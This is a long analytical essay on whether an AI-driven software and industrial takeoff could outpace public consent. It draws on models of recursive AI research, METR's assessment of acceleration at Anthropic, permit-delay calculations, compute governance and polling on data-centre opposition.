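- The return to research is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They set it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. One extra point on the index takes roughly 15% more efficiency.
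- The response of research effort to capability is the percentage by which one extra point on the index raises a lab's research productivity. They had almost no direct evidence on this.

If it takes 15% more efficiency to gain a point, the loop sustains itself only if that point makes research at least 15% more productive. A rough estimate of the actual gain comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, so the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself.

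They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that AI tends to raise research output by less than it speeds up people's own tasks, because labour is only part of what research needs. But they think the return on each point has been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so an average over 16 points might hide a feedback loop that has recently become stronger. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

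The loop could also pass the threshold briefly and then fall below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If a component that AI can't improve uses half of a system's computing power, even unlimited progress on the rest only doubles the system's efficiency. Some improvements also have natural limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

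A core loop too weak to accelerate AI progress by itself might still do so in combination with economic loops, in which better AI brings in money that buys the chips and data to make AI better still. In the extended version of the model, progress accelerates if the combined strength of these loops exceeds 1. If the core loop supplies 0.6, the economic loops would have to supply more than 0.4. Progress could then accelerate only while companies could keep building and powering data centres, so permission to do so would matter from the start.

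Cunningham and colleagues recognise this danger. They write that political and social barriers could stop a technically possible acceleration "in its tracks", and cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. They add that if growth in computing remains important, even minor obstacles to selling models would slow it by reducing revenue. They also distinguish work that AI could automate from work it has automated, since regulation might keep people employed in research that AI could do.

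### Better AI and cheaper AI

Standard models of research treat all researchers as interchangeable, so they imply that a large enough number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives this example. Tadepalli, an economist at the AI governance institute GovAI, finds the implication implausible and instead models research as many different tasks, only some of which AI can do.

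AI can then become more capable, meaning it can do a larger share of the tasks, or more efficient, meaning it does the same tasks with less computing. An explosion requires both, because if only efficiency improves, the lab has plenty of AI labour for the tasks AI can do but must wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the lab spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of automated researchers that can run on the same chips.

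Tadepalli estimated whether efficiency and capability are each improving fast enough. He estimated that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, a return of 1.07 doublings, which is barely above the 1 needed. For capability, the return is 3.45. He estimated capability from the length of task that AI can complete, which METR, an independent evaluator, found had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Under his assumptions about how work divides into long and short tasks, each doubling of task length automates about 60% of the research work that still required people.

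He then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input. In 49% of the draws, both returns exceeded 1 and an explosion followed. He cautions that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the draws. Learning exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Existing estimates of that speed differ by a factor of about ten.

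Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, however, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop an explosion. The omission also affects his estimate of the efficiency return, which he gets by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff. Staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues assume that all research inputs, including chips for experiments, have together tripled each year. Using their figure would lower the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.84, below the threshold.

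Other estimates of the same quantity fall on both sides of 1. Forethought based its even odds for the software loop on Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, which comes from progress in computer vision. Tadepalli collects estimates from other researchers, including 0.83 for chess programs and 1.89 for language models. Researchers in all these fields had growing supplies of computing power, so the estimates might be too high for a period when the supply stops growing.

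There is some evidence that software gains depend on larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. The rest came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If a lab stopped getting new chips, it might keep finding such innovations but be unable to use them fully.

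Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but thinks it has a small effect. The bias is large when somebody measures a 2020 innovation on the much bigger computers of 2025. But he guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the previous one, and computing grows much less in that time. In his invented example, a company trains its 2026 model on 3 × 10^25 operations. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match that model, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. With the 2025 amount of computing, they would have been 2.5 times as efficient.

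The correction looks modest, but it could matter because the estimates are so close to the threshold. On Davidson's illustrative numbers, it would lower the return by about a quarter, from 1.2 to about 0.9. The true correction could be smaller, and he asks AI companies to publish the data that would show its size. Cunningham and colleagues offer another reason for optimism. Researchers may have found algorithms that need large computers because they expected to have such machines, and might look for other kinds of algorithms if chips became scarce.

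### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

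Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment very uncertain.

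These public figures were the weaker part of METR's case, since Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said it was removing confidential details that could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

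According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottlenecks or steeply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The redactions matter a great deal for the third premise because outsiders can't check the reasons for METR's opinion on whether a shortage of chips would stop the software loop.

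Anthropic had earlier been more cautious in public, writing in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures for one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

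### How progress can double without sustaining itself

METR's finding and the estimate that the loop has only about 60% of the strength it needs can both be true. METR measured how fast Anthropic was improving while its staff and computing were growing. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether progress would keep accelerating if staff and computing stopped growing.

For example, suppose the loop has half the strength it needs to sustain itself, and new staff and chips raise a lab's software efficiency by 10%. The better software makes the lab's AI a better researcher, which adds another 5%. That gain leads to another 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. The total approaches 20%, twice the gain from the new staff and chips alone.

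If the return to research is 1, a loop with a fraction *s* of the strength it needs to sustain itself eventually multiplies the effect of outside inputs by 1/(1 − *s*). At *s* = 0.6, the multiplier is 2.5. A loop well below the threshold can therefore account for a doubling of speed like the one METR measured, although the full multiplier takes time to build up. If the lab stopped adding staff and chips, growth would slow unless the loop were at full strength, because each round of improvement would be smaller than the last.

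Large gains in researchers' productivity also seem to produce much smaller gains in overall AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must make the discovery of better algorithms two to three times faster to double the pace of overall progress, because capability also depends on training compute, which AI research does not speed up. Discovery requires both labour and experiments. If they matter about equally, AI has to make labour four to nine times as productive. The required figure rises as the easy discoveries run out, and may be ten by now. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

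Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the current gain at about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close to her estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows a similar gap, reporting that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Progress has roughly doubled alongside that increase, which suggests that something other than the supply of code limits research, although lines of code are a poor measure of research.

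In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the other input is computing for research. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Once AI had made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing to match. After allowing for this, he puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50% rather than at 80%.

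The same formula affects the estimate of 9% per point. If computing stays fixed, a twelvefold gain in labour raises research effort only about fourfold. That is less than 9% per point over 16 points, and Anthropic's newest internal models have presumably gained more than 16, which would lower the average further. So even reports of a twelvefold gain don't put the average above the 15% threshold. They could still be consistent with a loop that recently passed the threshold, if most of the gain came with the last few points.

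There are also reasons to expect a stronger loop. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so careful forecasters have recently guessed too low. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence either, thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The public evidence shows that the loop already speeds up AI research, but not that it could continue without more chips.

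### Computers are still arriving

Anthropic's account of its training runs gives the third premise some support. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text during the first stage of its training. He says algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had typically overestimated the number of operations used.

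He still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His statement about training applies to most models, not all. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, may have used more computing.

A training run of 10^26 operations is small relative to existing computing capacity. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second and draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. If the 946-megawatt Colossus 2 contained only H100s and ran them at a third of their top speed, it could complete such a run in about five days. Newer chips are more efficient. Companies that already own large data centres therefore have ample computing capacity to train new models, and any shortage would come from experiments and running AI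 systems as researchers.

Kaplan gives software a larger role than some earlier researchers did. Whitfill and colleagues attributed only 46% of the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete to better algorithms, and the rest to more training compute. If that were right, freezing the size of training runs would cut progress to a little under half its former speed, even if researchers kept discovering algorithms as quickly as before. Kaplan's figures suggest a smaller loss. But his evidence, like everyone else's, comes from a period when researchers had more chips to experiment with each year, and the algorithms he credits might have come more slowly without that growth.

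The supply of chips is still growing rapidly. Epoch AI reports that quarterly chip sales double every nine months, or grow about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues relied on an earlier Epoch figure of 3.3-fold.

A company could also get more computing for research without building anything, by using chips that now serve customers. OpenAI's 100-fold shift towards AI coding systems shows how quickly a company can change how it uses its chips. This option is limited, since customers pay for the chips, and a company that had moved all its computing to research would need new supplies of chips. But it might double research compute several more times after local voters had stopped new data centres, and a software loop of strength 0.6 would turn those doublings into more progress than they would produce without the loop.

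### Learning from the outside world

The estimates so far mostly concern tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs or an algorithm that trains a model faster. AI can practise these repeatedly inside a data centre. A company would find it much harder to test, without other people's help, whether its AI gives good medical advice or can manage a factory. If AI must learn such things from real use, the company needs patients, employers and customers who agree to let the AI try.

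Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a difference between narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, and broad ones, which make it useful in the wider economy. The core loop needs only narrow capabilities, so software could improve faster and faster with little effect on the economy. In their example, AI might solve old puzzles in mathematics and make breakthroughs in computational chemistry while progress in messier fields remains slow. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show whether broad capabilities have accelerated too.

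A lack of data might also hold back the core loop itself. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", meaning that much of what looks like cleverer algorithms is better training material. Filtering the text that companies collect from the internet can probably help only once. Companies also buy new exercises and expert examples, and can keep doing so. But if AI needs records of real work, such as a hospital's decisions and what happened to its patients, a company has to get them from whoever holds them.

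Cooperation of this kind gives outsiders some control over AI progress, but it isn't democratic consent. A hospital that refuses to share its records protects its own patients, but a rival hospital can still agree to share. A government has more power to keep AI companies from learning through real use, because it can stop a company from releasing a model, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos and Fable in June. The company would then lose its customers' feedback as well as their money. Requiring approval before release could therefore slow even internal research, if that research depends on real use.

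There are several ways around the problem. AI systems could design realistic exercises for one another, and companies are only beginning to learn how to build good ones. AI companies can also learn from their own employees, thousands of whom already use the newest models for work including management, negotiation and accounting. Most importantly, an AI that had become extremely good at improving algorithms might discover one that learns from very few examples or keeps learning while people use it. Cunningham and colleagues mention this as a way for narrow progress to quickly become broad. Such a system would still need some contact with the outside world, but a few willing customers might provide enough.

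## How much do permission delays slow the physical phase?

Waiting for permission would probably slow the growth of robots and factories only moderately at first. Growth would start slowly for technical reasons anyway, and the first robot makers could move into existing buildings. The delay could matter much more later. If AI could build a factory in weeks, a year's wait for each approval would become the main limit on growth. The argument's fourth premise, that seeking permission adds real delay to physical expansion, therefore depends on how fast the technology is and on whether every new factory needs its own approval.

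### Why factories would start later than software

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect physical growth to take off after AI software does and to be slower at first. Almost all of their reasons are technical. They expect AI to master manual work last, much as chip production comes last among the three feedback loops, and they note that data about physical tasks is expensive to collect. They also expect robots to improve more slowly, guessing that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. And a company that has trained a capable AI can run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfected design.

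All of this would be true even in a country with no planning laws. Davidson and Hadshar mention regulation only briefly, as one of several human factors that could slow AI's spread through workplaces. They add that people might choose to stop an industrial explosion partway.

They expect the physical phase to have three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robot factories run without people and build more robots and factories. In the third, which they call nanotechnology, machines far smaller than today's robots build almost any structure, and do it faster because small things take less time to make.

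The first stage needs no new robots. Workers could carry phones with cameras and microphones, and AI could watch them, advise each one and reorganise whole factories. The note estimates that this would raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies a factor of two for bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, three for running every firm as well as the top firms, and two for office workers switching to manual jobs, then rounds the product of twelve down to ten. It also warns that the higher productivity might come at the expense of some of workers' freedom.

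For the second stage, they estimate that the number of robots might at first double about once a year, using current physical technology run by abundant AI labour. The most recent doubling of the world's industrial robots took six years. One of their two calculations starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces about half the value of its own buildings and equipment. If it made only more factories, it would double in about two years, and they think very capable AI managers could cut that to a year or less.

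The other calculation starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes rented factory space, and robots that had to build their own factories within weeks would cost much more. After correcting for this and for cheaper AI labour, they again get about a year, though they trust this method less. The uncertainty is large, and they end their appendix by saying that the first doublings will probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades".

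Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gets a similar answer from much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if robots and chips replaced all its workers. He finds that output would double roughly every year with 2017 production methods.

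That rate applies only after the economy's mix of production has changed. Today's economy makes many consumer goods and relatively few machine tools, so Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time and about two more to double again. A first doubling that slow would again look like the physical phase of the argument, even though planning boards would not have caused the delay.

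His longer series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, also gives a reason to doubt the tenfold gain from AI-directed workers. With free labour, the highest possible growth rate rises from 0.61 a year at current operating hours to 1.38 if every plant runs around the clock. This suggests today's machines could produce only a little over twice what they do now. The rest of the gain would have to come from better methods or from new machines, which need factories.

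### How a lag slows growth

An automated economy grows by turning its output into more factories, and a simple model shows what happens when the factories take time to open. Suppose the economy would grow at a rate *a* if every new factory worked immediately, but each one actually starts work a time *T* after the economy invests in it. The factories opening today then come from the output of *T* ago, when the economy was smaller. If it grows at a steady rate *g*, its size back then was *e*^(−*gT*) of its size now, where *e* is about 2.718, so

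*g* = *a* × *e*^(−*gT*)

An economy that would double every 12 months without a lag has an *a* of 0.69 a year. With a one-year lag, its growth rate *g* falls to about 0.44 a year, and it doubles every 19 months. Growth is slower because it depends on the economy's size a year earlier, which was 64% of its present size, and 64% of 0.69 is 0.44.

| Doubling time with no lag | With a 3-month lag | With a 1-year lag | With a 3-year lag |
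|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14 months | 19 months | 29 months |
| 1 month | 2.4 months | 5.1 months | 10.6 months |

The lag limits growth more as technology gets faster. If the lag stays at three years, technology that is twelve times as fast makes the economy grow only about 2.7 times as fast, because the factories opening today come from the economy of three years ago, which was about a tenth of its present size.

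The formula leaves out many things, including raw materials, but its results are close to those of more careful work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a growth rate of 0.79 a year with no lags and 0.58 with a half-year lag on everything. The formula gives 0.59 for the half-year lag. With a two-year lag on buildings alone, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives 0.49. The formula gives 0.45 if the lag applies to half of the economy's capital, which is roughly the share made up of buildings.

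The posts also show that *T* is usually shorter than the construction time. A builder pays for a factory bit by bit, so the average dollar is spent about halfway through construction. A factory that takes two years to build therefore has an effective lag of about one year.

*T* is the engineering lag plus the consent lag, and only the consent lag counts towards the argument about takeoff. This is what happens if every factory also has to wait a year for approval:

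| Doubling time with no lag | Engineering lag | Doubling time with no consent lag | Doubling time with a 1-year consent lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 year | 19 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| 1 month | 3 months | 2.4 months | 5.9 months |

With ordinary construction speeds and roughly the growth Binder expects, a one-year wait for permission to build each factory lengthens the economy's doubling time by a bit over a quarter. If robots build much faster but the rest of the technology stays the same, the wait lengthens the doubling time by almost half. With technology that could otherwise double the economy in a month, the wait makes doubling take about two and a half times as long.

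These figures are closer to an upper limit than a best guess, partly because waiting for approval before construction ties up very little. The steel, machines and robot crews can go to a site that already has permission. A lawsuit that keeps a finished factory shut ties up all of them, so a year's delay at the end of a project reduces growth far more than a year's delay at the beginning. This difference disappears once the approved sites run out, because the steel, machines and crews then have to wait for approval too.

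The other reason is that companies can apply early. If a permit takes a year and the economy doubles every 19 months, companies need to apply for only about one and a half times as many factories as they can build now, which is normal planning for them. If the economy doubles every 2.4 months, they need to apply for about 33 times as many. Few banks would lend against such applications, and few towns would take them seriously.

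### One approval or many

If a legislature takes a year to authorise robot factories in general and requires no further approvals, growth starts a year later but proceeds at the same pace. If each factory needs its own year-long approval, growth is slower, and the delay increases for as long as growth lasts.

If an economy doubles about every 19 months when no permission is needed, it grows to about 85 times its original size in ten years. A single one-year wait at the start reduces that to about 55 times. If every factory has to wait a year, the economy doubles every 24 months and grows to 32 times its original size. After twenty years, the economy with the single wait is still one year behind, at roughly two thirds of the size it would have reached without delay, while the economy with repeated waits is at about one seventh.

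A queue could slow growth even more than a fixed wait. Planning boards have a limited number of evenings for hearings. Suppose the boards in some region could handle four times as many applications as they get now. An economy that doubled every 19 months would fill that capacity in about three years, and one that doubled every 2.4 months would fill it in five months. After that, the boards would approve the same number of factories each year, and growth would no longer compound unless companies built larger factories or won approval for many at once. Officials could use AI to read the applications, but a public hearing would still take an evening.

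If case-by-case approval slows construction, legislators who want to slow an industrial explosion have a reason to keep it, and those who want speed have a reason to replace it with a general law. A general law is just as democratic, but legislators who pass one give up the chance to say no later, when there are far more factories than anyone imagined.

Voters could slow growth by changing what the economy builds, which would not count as consent lag because it would not make builders wait longer for permission. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested only half its output, and spent the rest on housing, medicine and other things people want, would double every 20 months. That is about as slow as an economy that reinvests everything but has a one-year lag on each factory. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, switching completely from fossil fuels to solar power and batteries lowers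 the growth rate from 0.79 a year to 0.45, a slightly larger drop than a two-year lag on every building causes. A parliament that taxed robot output heavily, or refused to allow more coal, might slow the physical phase as much as all the planning boards together.

### Growing without new buildings

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of Epoch AI studied what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work. They estimate that a new factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. They do not say how much of the gap comes from permission delays, and some of it surely comes from China's dense networks of suppliers and builders.

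If permission delays explained the whole gap between Chinese and Western building times, they would slow growth considerably. Assuming the effective lag is half the building time, an economy that would otherwise double every year would double about every 14 months at Chinese speed and every 19 months at Western speed. After ten years, the economy building at Chinese speed would have grown more than 300-fold and the one building at Western speed 85-fold. Differences this large are one reason Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian countries could lose the race to build the most capable AI and still win the race for industrial dominance.

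But Western companies could refit existing factories instead of constructing new ones. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Ford converted its Louisville plant, which covers 3 million square feet, from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Denain and Rivière estimate that a plant of that size could make about 270,000 humanoid robots a year. Carmakers produce roughly 90 million vehicles a year with a similar output per square foot, so making ten million humanoids a year would take about an eighth of the floor space they already use. Companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

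A converted plant may still need a new air permit or a bigger grid connection, but the land is already industrial and the neighbours are used to a factory. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate also relies on existing capital, since they expect manufacturers to convert it to making robots first and build new factories only later, when better robots have made factories cheaper.

Parts would probably limit early humanoid production before permits did. Humanoids need precision gears called reducers at their main joints, and current world output would supply about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could multiply reducer output by ten to thirty under heavy demand. If that demand arrived at the end of 2027, they would expect 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and they find 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume ordinary human managers, so capable AI might do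 better. Even in wartime, with lavish government money, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

AI-directed labour needs even less from planning boards, because a company can give its workers phones without the town's permission. It may need the workers' agreement, however. In Germany, an elected works council has a legal say before an employer introduces equipment that can monitor staff, and unions elsewhere could bargain over it as the American dockworkers did over cranes. This could delay the first stage of an industrial explosion by years in some workplaces. But any permission would come from employees, and the wider public would have no more say than it had at the ports.

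Permission for new buildings would therefore matter little for the first few million robots. It would begin to matter once companies ran out of existing plants to convert, and by then the technology might be much faster than it is today.

### When organisations are slower than planning boards

Some researchers think the physical phase will be slow mainly because people and institutions change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that transformative economic effects would take decades. They distinguished between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those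 products across the economy, with a speed limit at each stage, and they rejected the idea of a fast takeoff.

If organisations need five years to learn how to run an automated factory, a one-year permit can go through in the meantime without causing delay, as it can when electrical equipment takes longer to arrive. The consent lag would be close to zero, and the fourth premise would fail because other steps take longer.

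Kapoor and colleagues count regulation among the bottlenecks. If a superintelligent AI found new drugs, for example, they would still have to go through clinical trials that take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues think analysts should then ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently, instead of simply concluding that the cures will come slowly. On this view, governments can shorten permission delays without giving up the protection, so forecasters shouldn't treat today's waiting times as fixed when predicting a takeoff.

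Binder thinks slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most. He expects AI workers to spread through the economy more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, and points out that businesses and consumers took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. He also argues that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters does not affect how fast factories can build more factories.

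That last point seems right, and it limits the argument from slow institutions. Hospitals and schools may well take decades to change, but a new company that designs its factories around robots from the beginning has no existing practices to replace. Its first factory might be slow to get working, but later ones could copy it, so the organisational delay would mostly happen once. Every new site would still need land, power and a local council vote. The consent lag is therefore likely to matter most for these new companies.

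Forethought's summary of a 2026 interview with Binder puts the doubling time at about a year "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". This claim is also hard to accept as it stands. The 2017 tables include whatever American firms were then spending to comply with regulations, but not the effect of long delays. At Binder's rate of 0.79 a year, the simple formula gives a doubling time of about 27 months if all capital has a three-year lag. Doubling in about a year is therefore compatible with expensive regulation, but not with regulation that delays every project for years.

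### Permission in the three takeoff scenarios

Forethought's three takeoff scenarios differ in how fast technology is improving when the physical phase begins, so permission delays matter to a different extent in each.

In the gradual scenario, better software and chip designs are not enough to make AI progress accelerate, so an explosion also depends on building more chip factories. Because of the long delays this involves, the explosion starts at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024, then speeds up until it doubles within months. The public has some say from the start, as in the slow takeoff that many economists expect. Case-by-case approval would slow the gradual takeoff by perhaps a quarter in its early years. Since this early phase is also the longest, legislatures would have time to decide whether to keep the approval requirement.

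In the bumpy scenario, where the software explosion fades early, how much permits lengthen the slow stretch depends on when companies apply for them. If the software explosion lasts a year and they apply when it begins, a 12-month permit will be ready just as they run short of chips, and the consent lag will be zero. If they wait until software progress fades, the permit will add a full year to the time before the first new factories open. Towns might also be more reluctant than usual to approve a chip factory during a year of alarming news about AI.

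Permission has its largest effect in the rapid scenario, where engineering delays have already shrunk by the time the physical phase begins.

All three scenarios end with extremely fast growth, which a one-year wait for each factory would rule out. To double every two months despite that wait, an economy would need technology that could otherwise double it in about a day. Davidson and Hadshar think robots could probably never double faster than every few days or weeks. The podcast includes a case for doubling every week. With a one-year delay on every factory, an economy that could grow that fast would instead double about every 14 weeks. It would still grow nearly fourteenfold in a year, far faster than any economy in history.

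A government that kept such a rule would face heavy pressure to drop it, especially if a rival had none. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, including of weapons. If the economy doubled every 14 weeks, the same head start would mean more than 150 times the production.

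## Does a say over data centres give the public a say over AI software?

A say over data centres gives the public some influence over AI software, but that influence takes effect slowly, and companies can escape much of it for a year or two. No law requires an AI company to get public permission before it improves an algorithm. But the algorithm has to run on chips, and the chips sit in buildings that a town can refuse. If software progress needs a growing supply of chips, people who can block data centres also have some control over the software.

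### Why chips are easier to control than algorithms

Compute governance is the study of how governments could steer AI through its computing hardware. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues set out the basic case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that computing power is easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other two things AI developers need, for four reasons. Large data centres are easy to detect because they use so much electricity. Sellers can withhold chips, since a chip is a physical object that only one owner can have. Officials can count chips and know how fast they run. And very few firms can make them, since the industry depends on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines.

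An algorithm is much harder to control than a data centre. A researcher can carry a good training method to a new employer in her head, and nobody can take it back once she has published it. A government that wanted to ban the method would first have to learn that it existed. Data centres are easier to notice. According to Fortune (2026), they already use about 4.4% of American electricity, up from 1.9% in 2018, and could use 12% by 2028.

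Most of this research concerns national governments. The US government can refuse export licences for chips, and the Dutch government can refuse them for ASML's machines. A town controls only land, and perhaps some of the water and power. The voters who have been refusing data centres therefore have almost no influence over the firms through which governments could restrict chips most tightly.

### Halting construction until AI is safe

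In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed using control over data centres to make AI safer. Their *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) opens with warnings from AI researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) describes the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the bill seeks to link data centres, the most visible form of AI in many communities, with the technology itself.

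The bill covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts with very dense or liquid-cooled server racks. Nobody could build or upgrade one, even if work had already begun, until Congress passed further laws. Those laws would have to require federal review and approval of AI products before release, spread the economic gains to workers, and let affected communities approve or reject each new site. In the meantime, the Commerce Department would have to block exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws.

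Companies now benefit when Congress delays, because they can keep building data centres. Under the moratorium, they would have to stop building until Congress acted. It would also be fairly easy to enforce, since inspectors can see construction from the road.

But the safety condition covers only released products, so Congress could satisfy the bill, lift the moratorium and still not require approval for internal deployment. A moratorium meant to slow a software takeoff would have to require approval before development. A Congress willing to pass such a law could also regulate training directly, so the main advantage of regulating data centres instead is that they are harder to hide than training runs.

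Before the midterms, the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, in PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). The Data Center Coalition objected that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), published by Resilience, a programme of the Post Carbon Institute, goes further and proposes a Limits to AI Act that would restrict the threats AI poses to people and nature.

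### What voters had in mind

Voters who reject a data centre may not be thinking about AI. In April, Gallup asked opponents of local data centres for their reasons. Fortune reported that half mentioned strain on resources, including water, energy and farmland, while about 22% mentioned quality of life, one in five utility bills and 16% pollution. A smaller share expressed unease about AI itself.

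Officials give similar reasons. *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* (Thomae, 2026) reports that Charlotte's city council unanimously adopted a 150-day pause in June to study infrastructure, noise and environmental effects. The Memphis draft law that Greenwood describes lists concerns about wastewater, traffic, lighting and vibration.

Cost clearly affects support for data centres. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of people supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12% if it would add $50. Lundry (2026), who tracked the local votes on election night, concludes in *Data Center Doldrums* that "this wasn't an AI election" but one about affordability, in which data centres were the part voters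 could see.

Other polls show widespread unease about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. "Too quickly" was the answer of 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

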